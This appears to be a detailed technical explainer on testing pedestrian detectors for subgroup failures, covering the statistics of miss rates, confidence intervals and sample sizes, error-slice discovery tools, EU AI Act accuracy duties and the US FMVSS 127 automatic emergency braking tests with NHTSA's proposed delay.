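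Hidden body parts had a much larger effect than pose, about 21 points for the hips, knees and ankles, and 12 points for the shoulders, elbows and wrists.

With about 195,000 pedestrians, even a trivial gap would be statistically significant, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues also calculated Cohen's h, a measure of the size of a difference between two rates:

h = 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂).

By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The average was 0.16 for leg position, 0.15 for side versus back views, and about 0.55 for a hidden knee. In the invented test, the difference between side and front views at night (40% versus 10%) is 0.73.

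Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate and the smallest gaps, and the paper presents it as the least biased detector. Whether it is depends on whether bias is measured as a difference or a ratio. At a threshold of 0.25, its miss rate was 2.5 points higher for side views than for back views, compared with 10.1 points for CSP. The published figures imply miss rates of about 6.7% for side views and 4.2% for back views with Cascade R-CNN, and 30.8% and 20.7% with CSP. Cascade R-CNN is clearly safer for everyone, but both detectors were about one and a half times as likely to miss a side view as a back view.

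The causes are less certain. Straight elbows are three times as common as bent ones in the test images, yet detectors miss them more often, so rarity does not explain the results. Detectors may miss people with legs together and arms straight because their narrow outline resembles a post. People standing still may also be in crowds or behind parked cars more often than people walking. Every gap kept the same direction among pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, so small size alone does not explain the gaps. The study did not split results by pose and light level together, the kind of split that revealed the worst group in the invented test.

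### Sorting errors by their relevance to safety

A miss rate counts a pedestrian 80 metres away on the pavement as heavily as one directly in front of the car. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) proposes sorting the errors so that the dangerous ones stand out. It uses CityPersons, which labels the pedestrians in the Cityscapes street images. Cityscapes also records which object each pixel belongs to, so software can work out what is hiding each pedestrian.

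They sort the real pedestrians, and therefore the misses, into five groups:

- clearly visible and close (the foreground, 348 pedestrians);
- clearly visible but farther away (the background, 1,269);
- hidden by objects such as cars or signs, or cut off by the edge of the image (364);
- hidden by other people (438);
- hidden by both (130).

The boundary between foreground and background comes from the distance a car needs to stop:

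distance = 2 m + 4 m + v² / (2μg) + v × t.

The 2 m is a safety margin, and the 4 m is the distance from the car's rear axle to its front. At a speed v of 8.33 m/s (30 km/h) and a low road friction μ of 0.3, braking takes 12 m. The car travels another 4 m during the system's reaction time t of 0.4 seconds. The total is 22 m, and at that distance a person 1.7 m tall is about 190 pixels high in these images.

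False detections fall into three types. A scale error is a box centred on a real pedestrian but of the wrong size. A localisation error overlaps a pedestrian with an IoU of at least 0.25. All other false detections are "ghosts". Feifel and colleagues consider these the most disruptive because a car might brake for someone who isn't there, whereas a second box on a real pedestrian does less harm.

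Researchers trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs, and compared the usual score with one that covers only foreground pedestrians and counts only ghost detections as false. Both scores average the miss rate over nine thresholds, chosen to allow between 0.01 and 1 false detections per image.

| Network design | Usual score | Foreground score |
|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
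| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 1.9% |

FPN-ResNet-50 moves from last place to second, and MDLA-UP-34 moves from second place to last. The top two detectors' foreground scores overlap across training runs, so there may be no real difference between them. The usual score mostly reflects distant pedestrians because there are many more of them.

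Feifel and colleagues also suggest choosing the highest confidence threshold at which the detector misses as few foreground pedestrians as possible, then counting the ghosts it produces at that threshold. The lowest count was 0.48 ghosts per image. Even at a threshold of 0.01, seven of the 44 detectors each missed one of the 348 foreground pedestrians.

Separating foreground from background pedestrians is sound, but the boundary needs to be chosen carefully. At 50 km/h the same formula gives a distance of about 45 m, so many "background" pedestrians would be close enough to matter. Pixel height is also a poor guide to a child's distance. A child 1.1 m tall reaches 190 pixels only within about 14 m, so at 20 m she would count as background. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car is never in the foreground group, however close, because the car partly hides her. A tester who has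 laser measurements can use real distances instead, and should report close but partly hidden pedestrians as a separate group.

### Finding subgroups that nobody labelled

All these splits depend on whether someone recorded the right conditions. If a detector often misses people carrying umbrellas and nobody has labelled umbrellas, those misses are scattered across every matrix. Researchers have developed software that looks for groups of images like this, which they call slices.

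Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, set the pattern for much of the later work. Their method has three steps:

1. Turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a network such as CLIP. Images with similar content get similar numbers, and CLIP can turn a phrase into numbers on the same scale.
2. Group images that have similar embeddings and also share the same true class and the same model output. A group might contain pedestrians in the rain that the model failed to recognise.
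3. Average the embeddings in the group and subtract the average for the whole class. What remains represents the group's peculiarity, and the software picks the phrase that matches it best, such as "umbrella".

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases in which they knew which group a model was weak on. Some groups were rare in the training data, some had wrong labels, and in others the model could rely on a misleading clue. Domino found the weak group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On ordinary photographs, its top phrase was the group's name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases. Because Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the known weaknesses, it cannot show that a model has none. The tests also used classifiers, not detectors.

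For detectors, the software has to examine individual objects, because one image may contain both a detected pedestrian and a missed one. *HiBug2* (2025) tags each object and searches for combinations of tags on which the detector performs poorly. On cars and pedestrians in the KITTI driving images, it produced between 2,014 and 4,808 groups for each of four detectors, far too many to check by hand. The worst tenth of the groups overlapped by 86% on average between detectors, which suggests that most of these weaknesses come from difficult scenes and not from one faulty detector.

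*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tags with full descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model generates descriptions of possible weaknesses, partly from general knowledge and partly from captions of the test images. A vision-language model then scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the description. The software keeps a description if errors become more common as the score rises.

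This approach can also describe false detections by what they show. One of its groups was rubbish containers that look like trucks. The tester can therefore use it to sort false boxes that have no true viewing angle.

To measure the results, three experts studied the errors of four detectors on about 12,000 images and defined 21 groups. GH-ESD proposed 102 groups, of which 74% were related to one of the experts' groups, and together they covered 90% of the experts' groups. HiBug2 proposed 3,666 groups, of which 36% were related to one of the experts' groups, and together they covered 71%.

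These figures are probably optimistic. The researchers removed all errors outside the experts' groups from the test data, which makes the task cleaner than it would be in practice. They also used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to suggest the descriptions and to judge whether two groups were related. Finally, the software looks for the steepest rise in errors among small sets of objects, some with as few as five, where chance alone can produce a steep rise.

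Some evidence suggests that the groups are useful. Zhang and colleagues retrained a Faster R-CNN detector and gave extra weight to images of bicycles partly hidden by a person. Its mAP for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images.

### How often proposed groups prove real

A feature common among the missed pedestrians may not explain why the detector missed them, so the tester has to count the pedestrians it found as well. Suppose 8 of the 15 unreported pedestrians in the invented test wore long coats. If 30 of the 60 pedestrians in that group wore long coats, the detector missed 8 of the 30 with coats and 7 of the 30 without, so the coats made almost no difference.

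Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people go wrong in this way. They showed 15 computer science students groups of images from Domino, from another method called PlaneSpot and from a random selection of errors. The students described where they thought the model was weak. For each description, the researchers looked for up to 40 matching images, whether or not the model had failed on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object class as a whole.

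| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All 136 descriptions tested | 51% |

About half of the suspected weaknesses were real. Domino clearly helped, but people still drew a wrong conclusion from its groups about a quarter of the time. The difference between PlaneSpot and random errors could be due to chance. The model named the objects in each COCO image but drew no boxes, so the rates for a detector may differ.

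Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fit most of the images in a group. Descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images on display were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Because the methods search for errors, they tend to pick out the images in a category that the model gets wrong and leave out those it gets right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) makes the same point and recommends collecting all the examples that fit a description before judging it. All three students who looked at a group gave the same description in only a quarter of cases.

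An example from *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for exploring a detector's errors, shows how easily this can happen. An expert wondered whether snow was causing a car detector to fail, searched for snowy images and adjusted a slider until the group included 5 false detections and 8 misses. The resulting recall of 27% is based on only 11 cars, of which the detector found 3, and the expert could see the errors while setting the group's limits. This search therefore cannot establish that snow is a problem for the detector, although it may well be.

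A tester can avoid the trap by writing the description first and then collecting new images that fit it, without looking at the detector's output. For umbrellas, the team could photograph people with and without them on the same streets, in the same light and from the same angles. If the detector misses clearly more of the people with umbrellas than of those without, annotators can add "umbrella" to the list of conditions, and the next test can include a matrix for it.

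## How much evidence makes a subgroup unacceptable

In the invented street test, the detector missed 24 of the 60 pedestrians seen from the side at night, or 40%. Suppose the team had agreed before the test that the detector may miss at most 10% of the pedestrians in any subgroup. Before rejecting the detector, the team needs to know whether one with a true miss rate of 10% could plausibly have missed 24 of the 60.

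### A range for each miss rate

A confidence interval is a range of true miss rates that fit the test result. If the team repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true rate. To find the Wilson interval, the tester considers every possible true rate p and keeps those that satisfy

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where n is the number of pedestrians. At p = 28.6% and n = 60, the right-hand side is 11.4 percentage points, so an observed rate of 40% is only just close enough. True rates below 28.6% drop out, and so do those above 52.6%. Solving for p gives the formula in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook:

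(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here r is the observed rate and z is 1.96. The results for the four pedestrian subgroups are:

| Subgroup | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval | Verdict at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, front | 36 of 1,200 | 3% | 2.2–4.1% | Pass |
| Day, side | 25 of 500 | 5% | 3.4–7.3% | Pass |
| Night, front | 24 of 240 | 10% | 6.8–14.4% | Undecided |
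| Night, side | 24 of 60 | 40% | 28.6–52.6% | Fail |

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), which works poorly when misses are rare. If a detector misses none of 20 pedestrians, this formula gives a range from 0% to 0%, although 20 pedestrians are too few to show that it never misses. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the simple interval can be unreliable even in large samples. When the true rate is 0.5%, the simple interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% with 592. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or a close relative. For larger samples, they prefer another interval, which gives nearly the same results as the Wilson interval.

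### Pass, fail or undecided

Side views at night fail because their whole interval lies above 10%. The team should not use the detector on dark roads until it has fixed the cause and retested the detector on new images. Both daytime groups pass, but only for daytime conditions like those in the test.

We can't yet tell whether the detector is acceptable on night front views, because the data fit both possibilities. NIST gives a similar example from manufacturing, where the limit on defective items was 10% and 13% of a sample of 200 were defective. The lower end of a one-sided 95% interval was 9.6%, so the sample was not enough to show that the true rate exceeded the limit.

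If a result is undecided, the team needs more images, and how many depends on how close the detector is to the limit. To pass, the observed miss rate has to be below 10% by more than 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / n). A detector with an observed miss rate of 7% passes with about 385 pedestrians, but one at 8% needs about 865 and one at 9% about 3,460. The team should choose the new sample size in advance, because recalculating after every image and stopping as soon as the interval drops below 10% makes the detector more likely to pass by chance.

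Until then, "undecided" should mean that nobody has shown the detector to be safe in that condition. If it counted as a pass, a developer could get a weak subgroup approved by testing very few pedestrians in it. With 3 misses among 30 pedestrians, for example, the interval for the miss rate runs from 3.5% to 25.6%. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which is about AI-generated survey answers, warns that thirty human respondents in a subgroup cannot support a strong claim in either direction.

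### When the detector misses nothing

Sometimes a detector finds every pedestrian in a subgroup, and the team wants to know how low the true miss rate must be. If the true rate is p and the pedestrians are independent of each other, the chance of finding all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim of "below 1%" at 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1% would get through it at most 5% of the time:

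0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07.

The team therefore needs 299 pedestrians without a miss. A claim of "below 10%" needs only 29, and "below 0.1%" needs 2,995.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same bound for small medical trials. In its example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing. If 7 patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. At 95% confidence, the "rule of three" approximates the upper limit as 3/n when none of n patients is affected. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups.

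A test that allows no misses often fails good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, finds all 299 pedestrians only 22% of the time. If the test allows one miss, it requires 473 pedestrians, and this detector's chance of passing rises to 32%.

If a detector detects all 299 pedestrians in a test, engineers would say it has shown 99% reliability with 95% confidence. ASTM standard E3291-21 defines reliability as the probability that a product will work "under specified conditions", so a test done only in daytime is no evidence of how reliable the detector is at night.

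The same formula explains why road testing alone can hardly prove that a self-driving car is safe. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (2018), Brian Smith quotes a calculation by the research organisation RAND that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another discussion on that list, Strigini (2025) points out that this reasoning assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. By that logic, a team that retrains its detector can't simply carry over the test count from the old version.

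### Many frames of one scene

These calculations treat each pedestrian as a separate piece of evidence, but video frames are not separate. If a detector misses a woman in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here m is the number of frames of each scene, and ρ measures how similar the results within a scene are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if every frame gives the same result. With 20 frames per scene and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so 2,000 boxes give about as much information as 190 independent ones.

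A correction this large can change a verdict. If the 500 daytime side views came in runs of 10 frames, again with ρ = 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 91 independent pedestrians. The interval would widen from 3.4–7.3% to 2.1–11.6%, and the verdict would change from "pass" to "undecided".

Using the reduced number as n in the Wilson formula is a reasonable approximation, and *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* examines more careful versions. A tester can also avoid estimating ρ by bootstrapping. Software draws whole scenes at random from the test, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original, and then calculates the miss rate. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

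Becker and colleagues did this in their November 2026 study of detector operating behaviour, which used street images from BDD100K. Each image comes from a different video, but up to 48 images shared the first part of their file names, so they treated each such set as one unit as a precaution. Their bootstrap drew whole sets, and no set appeared in both the training and test data.

### Subgroups too small to judge

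The study's main subject is a program that looks at one unlabelled image and estimates how a detector is performing under the current conditions, including its recall and precision at each threshold. To check the estimates, Becker and colleagues needed the detector's real performance in each group of test images, and in a small group that is uncertain too. They fixed a rule before counting any people. A group had to contain at least 200 images and 500 people to count towards the averages. Three of the six groups fell short:

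| Group | People in the test images | Remaining error when the true group is known |
|---|---|---|
| City, day | 8,817 | 0.008 |
| City, night | 2,813 | 0.010 |
| Residential, day | 612 | 0.017 |
| Highway, day | 375 | 0.030 |
| Residential, night | 55 | 0.058 |
| Highway, night | 94 | 0.086 |

In the last column, even a reference method that is given each image's group has much larger errors in the three small groups. This suggests that measured performance in those groups is mostly noise, which supports the rule. The study still publishes their results but labels them "descriptive only".

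In a separate experiment with simulated conditions, the researchers measured how this noise shrinks as the number of images grows. The typical error was 0.024 with 200 images and 0.0115 with 800, so quadrupling the number of images roughly halved it. They chose 1,200 images per condition, where the error was 0.0092.

Leaving small groups out of an average is sensible when evaluating an estimation program. It would be dangerous for a safety decision, because the rule removed two of the three night groups, including people on dark highways. A safety team should list such groups as undecided and collect more images of them.

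Medical research gives some support for a minimum of this size. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) ran simulations with subgroups of 25 to 800 cases. In the small subgroups, the statistical test reported a gap more often than the standard formulas predicted, but from about 200 cases the results were closer to the predictions. The right minimum still depends on the limit and the miss rate, and 60 pedestrians were more than enough to fail the night side views.

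### Testing many subgroups at once

The staged collection described earlier has 40 combinations of camera direction and light level. Suppose a tester compares each one with the rest of the test at the 5% level, and the detector actually works equally well in all of them. Each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%,

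and the tester should expect two.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses it after comparing each subgroup with everyone outside it. With 40 comparisons, each must meet the 0.125% level. The interval for night side views then widens to 22.6–60.4%, so they still fail the 10% limit.

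However, the correction makes real failures harder to find. If another group of 60 pedestrians had a true miss rate of 20%, twice the limit, an ordinary 95% interval would lie wholly above 10% in about 68% of tests, but the corrected interval would do so in only about 31%. This makes the correction a poor choice for a safety test, because an overlooked failure may lead to a death, whereas a false alarm only creates some extra work.

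A second sample is usually better, though it requires more photography. The tester uses the first test to choose a few suspicious groups, then collects new images of only those groups. With three groups, the correction divides by 3 instead of 40. The new images also remove a bias, since the group that looked worst out of 40 probably had some bad luck as well as a high miss rate.

To choose suspect subgroups, the tester should consider both the strength of the evidence and the size of the gap. A huge gap in a tiny group can be due to chance, while a large group can provide strong evidence of a gap too small to matter. The statistical toolbox *meval* (2025) ranks groups on each measure and adds the two ranks.

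Becker and colleagues followed a similar two-stage plan. They first compared two versions of the program on 142 simulated conditions and found a small difference, which was significant under some ways of calculating the interval but not others. They then wrote down three more specific hypotheses and tested these on 710 new conditions without changing the programs. All three hypotheses held up, but the new conditions were alterations of the same 1,650 photographs, so the result may not extend to new scenes.

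### Borrowing strength from other subgroups

Collecting a second sample of a rare condition can take months. In the meantime, a statistical model can combine a small group's results with those of the others, which statisticians call borrowing strength or shrinkage. A simple version is

adjusted rate = (misses + C × m) / (n + C),

where m is the overall miss rate and C determines how strongly the model pulls each group towards it. With m = 5.45% and C = 100, a group with 2 misses among 10 pedestrians moves from 20% to 6.8%. That is often a better guess, because 2 misses in 10 could easily be bad luck.

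The model can hide a real failure. With 5 misses among 10 pedestrians, the adjusted rate is 9.5%, just inside the limit. Yet a detector with a true miss rate of 5.45% would miss 5 or more out of 10 only about once in 10,000 tests, so the group almost certainly has a problem. Estimating C from the data helps, since C should be small when groups differ widely, but that estimate is uncertain when there are few groups.

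More elaborate models pull each group's estimated miss rate towards a prediction based on its conditions. For night side views, the prediction from the separate effects of darkness and angle was about 17%, while the observed rate was 40%. A model that gave the two figures equal weight would report about 28%. It would underestimate the failure the test was meant to find, which appears only when darkness and a side view combine.

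*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for models that return a set of possible answers instead of one. When data were scarce, methods designed to equalise or localise reliability returned unnecessarily large sets. Pooling everyone kept the sets small but left large gaps in reliability between subgroups. The paper's method, which uses random groupings, did better on small samples of simulated and medical data.

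Shrinkage is useful for deciding which groups to photograph next. But a group that fails on its own data should still count as failing, even if a model that borrows data from easier groups estimates that it passes.

### From the test's mix to the mix in use

Night side views made up only 3% of the pedestrians in the invented test. Suppose the vans will mostly work evenings, and a random recording on their routes shows that 30% of pedestrians are front views by day, 20% side views by day, 30% front views at night and 20% side views at night. The expected miss rate is then

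0.3 × 3% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 12.9%,

more than twice the 5.45% measured in the test.

Reweighting can also change what the team should fix first. Suppose the team can cut the miss rate either for daytime front views from 3% to 1% or for night side views from 40% to 30%. With the test's mix, the daytime improvement would lower the overall miss rate by 1.2 points and the night improvement by 0.3. With the mix on the vans' routes, the daytime improvement would lower it by only 0.6 points and the night improvement by 2.

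The new figure is less certain than the old one because 8 of its 12.9 points come from just 60 pedestrians. The margin of error is nearly 3 points either way, up from about 1. Reweighting also can't correct for conditions that nobody recorded, or provide a miss rate for fog if the test had no foggy images.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) instead uses weights to give subgroups a shared distribution before comparing them, as in the earlier comparison of front and side views. Predicting how many pedestrians the vans will miss requires weights that match the vans' actual routes.

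### A minimum, a gap or total harm

So far the standard has been a maximum miss rate for every subgroup. Its great advantage is that good results for other people cannot offset a bad result for one group. When a subgroup fails, the team also knows it must fix the detector or keep it out of that condition. The weakness is that the verdict depends on how finely the tester divides the data. A detector might pass on "night" as a whole, but every detector ever made may fail on "night, side view, dark coat, 60 metres", and a strict limit would then ban all of them.

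Some fairness researchers instead limit the gap between subgroups. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, who measure bias this way, cite earlier work that found detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. They argue that even small biases matter because so many vehicles will use the same software. A gap can also reveal a fixable fault, such as too few children in the training images, even when the miss rates for both groups are within the accepted limit. But limiting only the gap can favor a worse detector. A detector that misses 12% of adults and 14% of children has a smaller gap than one that misses 2% and 8%, but it is worse for both groups.

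Total expected harm allows for how often each condition occurs and what a miss does there:

expected harm = Σ (encounters × miss rate × harm per miss).

The case for weighting misses by expected harm is strongest when a condition is rare but deadly. Suppose a detector encounters 100,000 pedestrians, 10 of whom are lying in the road. It misses 5% of the others, about 5,000 people, but most of them are on the pavement or can step aside, so only one miss in 100,000 leads to a death. It misses 6 of the 10 lying in the road, and one in ten of those misses is fatal. The expected number of deaths is therefore 0.6 among the people lying in the road and 0.05 among everyone else. Yet the people lying in the road barely affect the average miss rate, and a subgroup minimum would protect them only if someone had defined them as a subgroup.

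However, the harm per miss is usually a rough guess, and the sum can justify sacrificing a few people. For example, an update that saves ten daytime pedestrians and kills five more at night reduces total deaths. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman objects to judging safety by net failure rates alone. He argues that concentrations of risk, including risk shifted from one group to another, significantly affect public acceptance.

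The three standards serve different purposes, and a team can use them together. A minimum for a short list of subgroups, chosen in advance, is probably the best basis for passing or failing a detector. An estimate of total harm helps the team choose that list and set stricter limits where a miss is deadlier. The gap is most useful as a warning that the training data may need attention.

### Who sets the limit

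Statistics can show whether a miss rate exceeds 10%, but not whether 10% is acceptable. The developer knows most about what is technically possible, but profits from a lenient limit. The pedestrians who bear the risk usually have no say in the purchase. This is a good argument for having a public authority set or approve the limit for products used in public, after hearing from the people exposed to the risk. An engineering team can still set stricter limits. Whoever sets the limit should do so before seeing the results.

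Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from systems the Act classes as high-risk, but gives no number and no minimum for subgroups. Recital 74 ties the level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art (European Commission, *Article 15* and *Recital 74*). In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), the European think tank CERRE was still working towards a usable benchmark for appropriate accuracy.

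The Act is more specific about testing and disclosure. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, testing must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, which is close to the rule of fixing the limit in advance. According to the law firm CMS, Article 10 requires test data to be sufficiently representative and to have suitable statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups of people concerned.

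According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must state the system's expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. Annex IV, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the technical documentation to cover accuracy for such groups as well as overall.

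For a high-risk detector, darkness would fit under "circumstances" and children under "groups". A provider that knew its detector missed 40% of side views at night would therefore have good reason to disclose this, but none of these provisions sets a miss rate at which it would have to withdraw the product. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the accuracy duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

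## Night and glare in vehicle safety tests and investigations

In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and other light vehicles. In its pedestrian tests, some in daylight and some in the dark, the car must stop or slow in time to avoid touching a mannequin. This is the kind of fixed limit that the AI Act lacks, though it applies to whole cars and not to detectors alone.

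According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, but only about half of pedestrian injuries do. There are therefore roughly three times as many deaths per injury in the dark as in daylight, which is a strong reason to test the two lighting conditions separately.

### What a track test measures

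A track test records whether the car touched the mannequin. The result depends on the camera, the detector, any radar, the software that decides when to brake, and the brakes. In its reply to carmakers' objections, NHTSA (2024) explains that the standard does not specify when or how hard the car must brake, as long as there is no contact.

To stop in time, a car needs a distance of

v × t + v² / (2a),

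where v is its speed, t is the delay between recognising the pedestrian and braking, and a is the deceleration. Suppose a car travels at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), has a delay of 0.5 seconds and slows at 9 m/s². It needs 8.3 + 15.4 = 23.8 m. If its detector recognises the mannequin 25 m away, the car stops with about a metre to spare. If the detector needs until 22 m, the car hits the mannequin at about 20 km/h.

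With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the same car would need only 20.4 m and would pass even with the slower detector. A pass is therefore weak evidence about the detector alone. A car with radar might pass even if its camera missed the mannequin completely. To find out why a car failed, engineers need a timestamped recording of each sensor's output.

Small variations in when a car brakes also matter. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, cited NHTSA research on three vehicles in which the time left before a collision when the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.7 m in 0.15 seconds.

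### The pedestrian tests in FMVSS 127

The standard uses an adult and a child mannequin and specifies their size, appearance, leg movement and radar reflection. Each test starts at any speed from 10 km/h up to a maximum that depends on the mannequin's path:

| Mannequin | Light | Highest test speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking across from the right | Daylight and dark | 60 km/h |
| Adult running across from the left | Daylight | 60 km/h |
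| Child running out from behind parked cars | Daylight | 50 km/h |
| Adult standing in the car's path | Daylight and dark | 55 km/h |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | Daylight and dark | 65 km/h |

Daylight means at least 2,000 lux, and dark means at most 0.2 lux, about the light of a full moon. The car has to pass the dark tests on both low and high beams. If it were tested only on high beams, a car that needs them to detect pedestrians would pass, then miss pedestrians when the driver dips the beams for oncoming traffic.

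The track conditions exclude fog, smoke, rain and driving towards or away from a low sun. This makes the results easier to repeat, but a car can meet the standard without being tested in glare. The tests also leave out children in the dark and people lying in the road. The braking system must work for pedestrians at speeds up to 73 km/h, but the track tests only go up to 65 km/h.

Two further tests check for false braking, one as the car drives over a steel plate and the other as it drives between two parked cars. Neither reproduces the reflections and lamps that probably cause many of the false detections at night.

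### One contact is a failure

Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and to let a car pass if it avoided contact in, for example, five of seven runs. NHTSA refused both requests. It also declined to cap the number of tests it may run on a vehicle.

The effect of that decision depends on how often NHTSA repeats a test. If the runs are independent, the chances of passing are:

| True chance of contact per run | One run | At least 5 of 7 without contact | All 7 without contact |
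|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 10% | 90% | 97% | 48% |
| 30% | 70% | 65% | 8% |

A car that hits the mannequin in one run out of ten would nearly always pass under the five-of-seven rule, and would usually pass a single run. The no-contact rule becomes hard to meet when there are many runs, whether of one test or several. If the car made one run on each of the three dark paths with each beam, it would have about a 53% chance of passing all six runs.

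A single run without contact is therefore poor evidence of a low failure rate, since even showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 such runs. The strict rule is still useful in practice, because a carmaker that wants to be confident of passing any run NHTSA might choose has to design the car with a margin.

The Alliance argued that the rule was impracticable. No vehicle in NHTSA's 2020 research met all the requirements. In tests of 2023 models, only one could avoid the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, and it still made contact in some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that this car had not been designed for the standard and cost less than the market average. It also cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. In those tests, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h in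 every run rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models.

The figures support NHTSA's view that the technology was improving quickly, but they are weak evidence that it would be ready for the night tests by 2029. Braking for a car is easier than braking for a pedestrian in the dark because a car is bigger, reflects radar well and has reflectors on the back.

### The proposal to wait until 2031

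On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until 2032 instead of 2030. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 vehicles had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

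The announcement does not state how many cars NHTSA tested, how many runs it did or how many ended in contact. These numbers are important for judging the delay. If a typical car hits the mannequin in one dark run out of 20, carmakers may need only better software and a little more margin. If it hits the mannequin in most dark runs, they may need different headlamps or sensors, which take longer to design into a car.

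The change is still a proposal, despite the word "extends" in the headline, and the public will have 60 days to comment after it is published in the Federal Register. The plan had already appeared in a March 2026 court filing in the industry's lawsuit against the standard, and that lawsuit is on hold. The law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* notes that the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

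Safety groups object to any delay. In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the extension "unnecessary", arguing that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that, by NHTSA's figures, 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

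The 90% figure is a poor answer to concerns about night performance, because a car can have automatic braking that does very little. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes what 20 carmakers promised in 2016. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, a qualifying system had to slow the car by 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both. The promise covered braking for other vehicles and included no pedestrian test. Consumer Reports' *NHTSA protects consumer safety, leaves strong automatic emergency braking rule intact* is more relevant, saying that many systems do not reliably protect pedestrians at night. This supports the case for a strong standard, but it also lends some support to NHTSA's claim that carmakers are not ready.

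The carmakers' best argument for more time is the risk of false braking. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold can help a car pass more tests in the dark, but the car may then brake hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind. NHTSA has asked for data on this. The risk is real but does not justify delaying every part of the standard equally, and better evidence could settle how serious it is.

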